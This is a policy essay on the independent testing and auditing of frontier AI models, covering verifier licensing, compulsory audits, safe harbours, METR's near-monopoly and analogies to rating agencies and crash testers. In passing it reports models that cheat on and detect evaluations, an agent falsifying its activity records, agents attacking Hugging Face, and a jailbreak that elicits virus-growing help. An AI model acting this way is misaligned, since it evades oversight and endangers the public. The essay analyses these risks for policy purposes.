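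Supporters of licensing think competition will improve the assessment methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes faster than any law can, so Congress should set the goal and let rival verifiers work out how to test for it. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that such a market will attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes.

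Verifiers compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer a lenient verifier to a clever one. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, but this is a serious threat only if somebody discovers the failure. If a lax verifier had three clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that exposed the verifier's poor work, it would have about a 74% chance of keeping its licence for ten years. Regular rechecks by a second verifier would expose failures much sooner, and the Under Secretary could require these rechecks under the bill's general rule-making power.

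The same clause could also make verifiers too cautious. An IVO keeps its licence if it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A verifier afraid of losing its licence might therefore list every weakness it could think of, and Tern's engineers would have trouble finding the virus problem among 200 recommendations.

Government testers have classified knowledge and don't need clients, but CAISI's troubles in 2026 show how easily politics can interfere with their work. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone can supply enough expertise or move fast enough. Licensing wouldn't remove the political risk, since the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and withdraws licences. An IVO that failed a company the administration favoured would have reason to fear losing its licence.

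It would make most sense for government to test for dangers that involve secrets, such as nerve agents, and for private verifiers to examine how companies behave. Government should also assign the verifier to each developer, as Gujarat now does with pollution auditors, but the bill lets developers choose from a list of licensed verifiers.

### What compulsory audits would change

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. This is an improvement, and it also helps evaluators, who now get access only by invitation. From 2028, a large developer will need an auditor every year, so evaluators can hire and train staff knowing there will be work.

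But the right of access belongs to whichever auditor the developer hires. Tern could replace a critical auditor after one year, and the engrossed text doesn't require it to explain why. Requiring developers to publish their reason for any change of auditor would make such a replacement more awkward.

Compliance audits could also make safety frameworks worse by encouraging vague promises. If a developer promises "a 20-day trial with 60 volunteers before each release", the auditor will notice any departure from it, whereas a promise of "appropriate biological testing" is almost impossible to break. After a few audits, lawyers will tend to prefer the vaguer wording. The federal bill would limit this by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, but Illinois only lists the topics they must cover.

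The market would be small, too. If eight developers needed an annual audit and one team could do four a year, two teams could do them all. Asking for "demonstrated competence" is reasonable, but it favours the few organisations that have already worked inside a developer. Official recognition helped a few credit rating agencies keep their position, and it could do the same for these organisations. Letting newcomers qualify as junior partners on other firms' audits would help them enter the market. The federal bill allows verifiers to subcontract specialised work, and Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia.

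The alternative to an imperfect audit is often no audit. An Illinois auditor would miss Tern's bad test but catch a skipped one, and a company racing to release a model is probably more likely to skip a promised test than to run a bad one. Starting with compliance audits is therefore reasonable, as long as legislators don't describe them as proof that a model is safe.

### Testing without permission

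None of these laws would help a researcher not hired by a developer. Suppose a doctoral student with an ordinary account discovers that a series of questions makes Tern's model explain how to grow the virus. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid trying to bypass safeguards. Tern could close her account, which would end the research, or threaten to sue her, so many people in her position would keep quiet.

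The EU code protects evaluators in the most detail. After releasing a model, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They promise no "legal or technical retaliation" over testing or publication, so they will not sue evaluators or close their accounts for either. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

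However, the promise covers evaluators the company has accepted under its published criteria. The student could apply, but if Tern turned her down and she tested the model anyway, the promise apparently wouldn't protect her. The Illinois whistleblower rules don't cover her either, because they apply to employees. Any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the act's definition mostly requires actual harm or a model that deceives its developer, and a dangerous answer to a student is neither.

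Brundage and colleagues ask policymakers and developers for "safe harbours", legal protections for people who test in good faith. Because a criminal looking for help with a virus would also claim to be a researcher, their proposal makes protection depend on following established best practices, and aims to keep everyone liable for real harm. A workable rule could protect the student if she reported the problem to Tern promptly, stopped testing once she had shown that it existed, and kept the dangerous details private. Tern would lose little by agreeing, since its own test had missed the problem.

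## Why few bodies dominate, and how they are challenged

A measurer has a monopoly when people who need a result have no second source of equal standing. It can keep that monopoly even when it has rivals. Anybody could have written a report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but only METR had spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, so a minister would hardly have given another report the same weight.

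Monopolies of this kind are narrower than METR's fame suggests. A business choosing between released models can consult Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI or Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena. A monopoly does damage mainly when its measurements are wrong, because nobody else is in a position to notice the error.

### Every outsider is a possible leak

If each outside organisation has a 2% chance a year of leaking something valuable, a company that admits five of them has about a 10% chance a year of at least one leak. The fifth adds nearly as much risk as the first, but it will usually find fewer new problems. So a company that weighs risk against benefit will admit only a few, and will prefer organisations that have already kept its secrets, which a newcomer has had no chance to do.

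Even METR, the favoured evaluator, has had security incidents. METR (2026) reports that in March an attacker found an app that one of its researchers had accidentally left open to the internet, stole a key and used about $600,000 worth of free model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many credits. In May, other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, probed its systems while a bug exposed a database where METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes nobody took the data.

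METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as preapproved computers, restrictions on what software can run on them, and separate authorisation for each request to a model. METR has since hired a security lead. A new evaluator with four employees would need much of this before a developer trusted it with an unreleased model. But as more companies share confidential information with METR, an attacker can gain more by breaking into it.

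Companies also control which individual evaluators they admit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* mentions the idea of developers barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Each company would then need its own evaluator, which would spread the work. But each evaluator might have a monopoly at its company, and none could compare what it saw there with what happens at other companies.

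### Why people keep quoting the same number

A number becomes more useful as more people quote it, because a speaker no longer has to explain it. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors poring over METR's time-horizon chart, and AI companies competing to beat one another's scores on it. An investor who wants to compare this year's models with those of 2023 needs a measure that someone has applied to both. A rival launching a better measure today would have to test the old models, and developers have withdrawn some of them.

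Criticism rarely displaces a widely recognised number. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin argued that METR had based its human completion times on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. The same article acknowledged that Transformer regularly cites METR's graph. A publication can print the criticism and still cite the graph without hypocrisy, because a journalist explaining a claim about progress may have no other number that readers recognise.

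The chart may therefore stay popular after it stops being useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update by METR's own staff, says that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

### Access teaches the skills that win more access

METR red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and OpenAI's that summer. By November, OpenAI had provisionally agreed to another, broader assessment, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each job taught METR things about how these systems fail that it could not have learned from outside the companies, and made it the obvious choice for the next.

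A newcomer might be better at this work but have no way to show it. Developers can give new evaluators that chance through small jobs, as Anthropic does for SecureBio with its lowest tier of access. NDTV reports that Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face. Hugging Face would bring unusual experience, because another developer's agents attacked it.

### Too few people

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation lacks talent more than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had about 35 staff at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and has since raised commitments of five times that in six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that it still had fewer than 50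 full-time staff.

Evaluating models is also getting harder. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). New laws would increase the demand for evaluators. A Massachusetts proposal would give independent verifiers advance access to models and the power to question companies, but Irwin (*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026) warns that too few people have the skills to staff such a regime, and that training them may take longer than many realise.

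Vals AI has had less trouble growing. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to roughly 30 this year and raised $40 million. Testing released models doesn't require staff whom a developer will trust with secrets. This suggests that the shortage is worst where evaluators need both technical skill and a developer's trust.

Large firms can use money to overcome some of these barriers. Anthropic chose Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it says funding for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Arrangements like this add an evaluator, but one with a financial tie to the company it evaluates.

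Developers could also shrink the field by buying evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. If Goodfire had accepted, every other developer would have lost it as an outside evaluator.

### What a second evaluator adds

If two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, only 4% of dangerous models would get past both (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04).

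Evaluators that work under the same restrictions will do worse than this. In 10% of cases, say, the only evidence of the danger is in records that the developer shows to neither of them. Each still misses 20% of dangers overall, so in the remaining 90% of cases its chance of a miss, q, must satisfy 0.10 + 0.90q = 0.20. That makes q about 0.11. If the misses in those cases are independent, the chance that all of n evaluators miss the danger is

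0.10 + 0.90 × qⁿ

The probability that two evaluators both miss the danger is about 0.11, almost three times what it would be if their misses were independent. A third evaluator lowers it to 0.101, and adding more can't bring it below 0.10. Better access would lower it further. If the developer opened enough records to halve the blind spot to 5%, the probability for two evaluators would fall to about 0.06.

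The calculation also assumes that the developer can't choose which report to publish. If it can, adding a second evaluator with independent misses raises the chance of a falsely clean report from 0.20 to 0.36 (1 − 0.80²).

Having several evaluators helps when they can see different things, test in different ways and publish whatever they find. OpenAI's four assessors only partly meet these conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows that they mostly have different jobs, which covers more ground but leaves many questions to a single assessor. Boise State Public Radio reported that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, so they would all miss a warning that appeared only there.

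Courts can obtain records that no invited evaluator sees. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and a lawsuit is a slow and hostile way to measure AI capabilities and risks, but the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, which METR can't do.

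### How official recognition protected the rating agencies

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules on the capital brokers must hold in case their investments lose value, letting them hold less against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". SEC staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch as such organisations. The three were already well established, so the rule didn't create their dominance, but it gave brokers a legal reason to use recognised agencies whether or not they thought the ratings were accurate.

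The SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The SEC had no formal published criteria and looked largely at whether the market already relied on an agency, which a newcomer could hardly achieve without recognition. Congress made registration easier in 2006 and told regulators in 2010 to stop relying on ratings in their rules. These changes came late and did little to reduce the share of the big three, which still account for about 95% of outstanding ratings.

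Governments have begun to recognise AI evaluators too. In early 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models, announced a partnership with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Developers could test a model once with Scale, using methods that Scale and the institute had designed together, and choose to share the results with government institutes around the world. A few months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale. There is no evidence that the purchase affected any test, but a government that endorses an evaluator needs a way to withdraw the endorsement when the evaluator's ownership changes.

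California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both, according to CNBC. A registry can help newcomers if its entry criteria are public and applicants can qualify by demonstrating their skill on public models. If it requires experience inside a frontier developer, it will repeat the SEC's mistake, because the developers decide who gets that experience.

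### Two crash testers

American car buyers have had two major sources of crash test results since the 1990s. The federal road safety regulator began publishing results in the late 1970s, from tests that drove cars straight into a wall at 35 miles per hour. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, began rating cars with a test in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour.

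In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a crash test that revealed a weakness older tests had missed. Only 25% of the car's front hits the barrier, much like clipping a tree. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested, only three were rated good or acceptable. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, but some did so mainly on the driver's side, where the institute had tested them. When it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating there.

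This rivalry works because the testers run different tests and the insurers lose money when cars protect people badly. Both can also test cars without an invitation, unlike testers of unreleased AI models. Insurers have less reason to pay for AI tests, because some exclude AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. That could give insurers a reason to fund an AI equivalent of a crash-test institute, although the institute would still need access to unreleased models.

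The passenger-side result also shows the risk of relying on any single test for long. The manufacturers had improved what the institute measured, which wasn't necessarily cheating, and AI developers can be expected to do the same.

### The ranking the World Bank abandoned

The World Bank's Doing Business report, first published in 2003, eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments changed laws to move up the ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

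The Bank suspended the ranking in 2020 after finding irregularities in its data. Lawyers it hired to investigate reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management, while the Bank was asking member countries for more capital. The changes put China 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021. Its replacement didn't appear until October 2024 and covered only 50 economies at first.

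China was a subject of the ranking and a shareholder in the Bank, which produced it. The Bank's authority also increased the temptation, because no government would have cared about seven places in a ranking that nobody read. METR's position at Anthropic is less compromised because Anthropic doesn't own or fund it, but Anthropic controls something METR badly wants.

Before the scandal, economists at the Center for Global Development had used the Bank's published data to show that changes in method explained much of the movement in some countries' ranks. Outsiders can check METR's time-horizon work in the same way because METR released its code and raw data, but they can't do this for its redacted report on Anthropic.

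### Who measures what

Dominance also affects which subjects get measured. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. They scored each report on each subject, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. They also interviewed ten people who work for developers.

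Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The gap is real, but it probably overstates the outsiders' advantage. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a study that ignored the subject would rarely have entered the sample. A developer, however, would average only 0.86 if it evaluated two of the seven subjects in full detail and ignored the rest. The scores also measure how much a report discloses rather than the quality of the test it describes.

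Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though some had shown earlier that they could report them. One interviewee said of this subject that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data or moderation labour, and outsiders hardly covered it either, because they lack the records. Developers therefore have a monopoly on measuring such subjects, and more outside evaluators couldn't break it without access to those records.

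Outsiders also follow fame. American models attracted the most outside evaluation, followed by Chinese ones, while less popular models received far less. And the sample leaves out the work of METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute with developers, because it mostly concerns other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study therefore can't show how well anyone covers catastrophic risks. Putting its findings together with the arrangements of 2026 gives roughly this picture:

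| Question | Main source, early December 2026 | Is there a second source of equal standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Which released model is most capable overall? | Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI | Yes |
| How long a software task can a model complete? | METR | No, though the UK institute measures cyber tasks |
| How much does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | METR | No |
| Could a model help with weapons, judged against secret knowledge? | US and UK government institutes | Partly, while Washington lets both test |
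| Is a released model biased or offensive? | University researchers | Yes |
| How much energy did training use? | The developer | No |

### Two ways of ranking every model

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI try to summarise a model's general ability in one number. Artificial Analysis runs a set of tests itself and takes a weighted average of the results. Anyone can see how it calculates a score, but when it replaces tests that have become too easy, readers can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

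Epoch's Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. In simplified form, a model of ability C has an expected score on a test of difficulty D of

1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D)))

For example, a model that has taken only an easy test (D = 0) and scored 95% has a C of 2.9, while a model that has taken only a hard test (D = 3) and scored 50% has a C of 3.0, so the two are about equally able. Averaging each model's scores would have put the first far ahead. The method depends on other models having taken both tests, because Epoch needs their scores to work out which test is harder.

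Epoch originally set its scale so that 2024's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and 2025's GPT-5 scored 150. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. On the original scale, Fable is further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Competition between the indices is healthy. When they rank two models differently, readers learn that the order depends on the method. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both indices have drawn on well-known public tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If those questions leak into a model's training data, its scores on both indices will rise.

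Epoch's index has also started to benefit from being familiar, and METR relied on Anthropic's own version of it to estimate the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails only when Anthropic's internal models are included, and Epoch can't test those. The method is published, so others can do the calculation, but only Anthropic has the data on its internal models.

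### Bodies that weigh other people's measurements

A government faced with many measurements may want a single assessment of them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides one for published research on general-purpose AI. It makes specialist findings usable for officials who would never read the original studies, and its many contributors can catch mistakes that one evaluator would miss.

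The report runs no tests of its own, though, so it is not a second source of measurement. If METR overestimates how quickly time horizons are growing, and the report repeats the figure, a minister who reads both still has only one measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, itself a tester, also provides the report's secretariat. At least five people named in the report's opening pages, including Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, helped write Brundage's proposal for frontier AI auditing, as did Bengio. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the two documents are not independent endorsements of outside evaluation.

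In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a newer body for similar work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's task is to summarise existing research every year without prescribing policy. Its membership gives it a better claim to speak to countries that have no frontier developer or testing institute. But it can't make an American company hand over a model, and the US government, which has the most influence over those companies, opposed the panel's appointment.

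Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, went further on 13 October 2026 and called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Reuters. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep such models off outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential dangers.

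The registry would be useful even if LeCun is right, because engineers learn from failures too. If six developers each saw an agent falsify its activity records once in a year, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but a registry would show all six cases. The body running the registry would also have a monopoly, and the World Bank's experience suggests separating the people who keep the registry from the governments and companies that pay for it.

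### One trusted measurer or several?

A single trusted measurer has advantages. Everyone can compare its results, and developers share their secrets with only one outsider. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors who work with several companies can notice patterns and spread good practice, which would be difficult for evaluators who each work with only one. Multiple evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly judges a safe model unsafe 5% of the time, and any objection delays a release, five independent evaluators would delay 23% of safe models.

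The staff shortage strengthens this case for now. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo is putting together a team of six for OpenAI. Splitting 40 skilled people among four competing organisations would leave each with ten, barely enough for one such team and a few colleagues to check its work.

But when only one body measures something, its mistakes can last for years, and if it loses access, the people who rely on it have no other source. The British institute was shut out of American models for only a few weeks in the autumn, and other testers could carry on. If Anthropic ended METR's access tomorrow, the public would have no outside account of how fast the company's research was moving. A measurer with no rival also has less reason to be careful, because nobody is likely to expose a careless judgement.

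The right number of testers depends on the question. For released models, having several independent testers places almost no burden on developers, and the crash tests show how much a new kind of test can add. For questions that involve a company's secrets, a full second team at every developer is probably unrealistic within the next year. A less demanding arrangement would be for one organisation to do the main investigation while two or three people from another read the unredacted evidence, choose some tests of their own and publish their disagreements.

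Those two or three people should be able to ask for records that the main team hasn't seen, since otherwise they would share its blind spots. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the auditors themselves. METR would be a sensible one to assess first, because so many people already rely on it.
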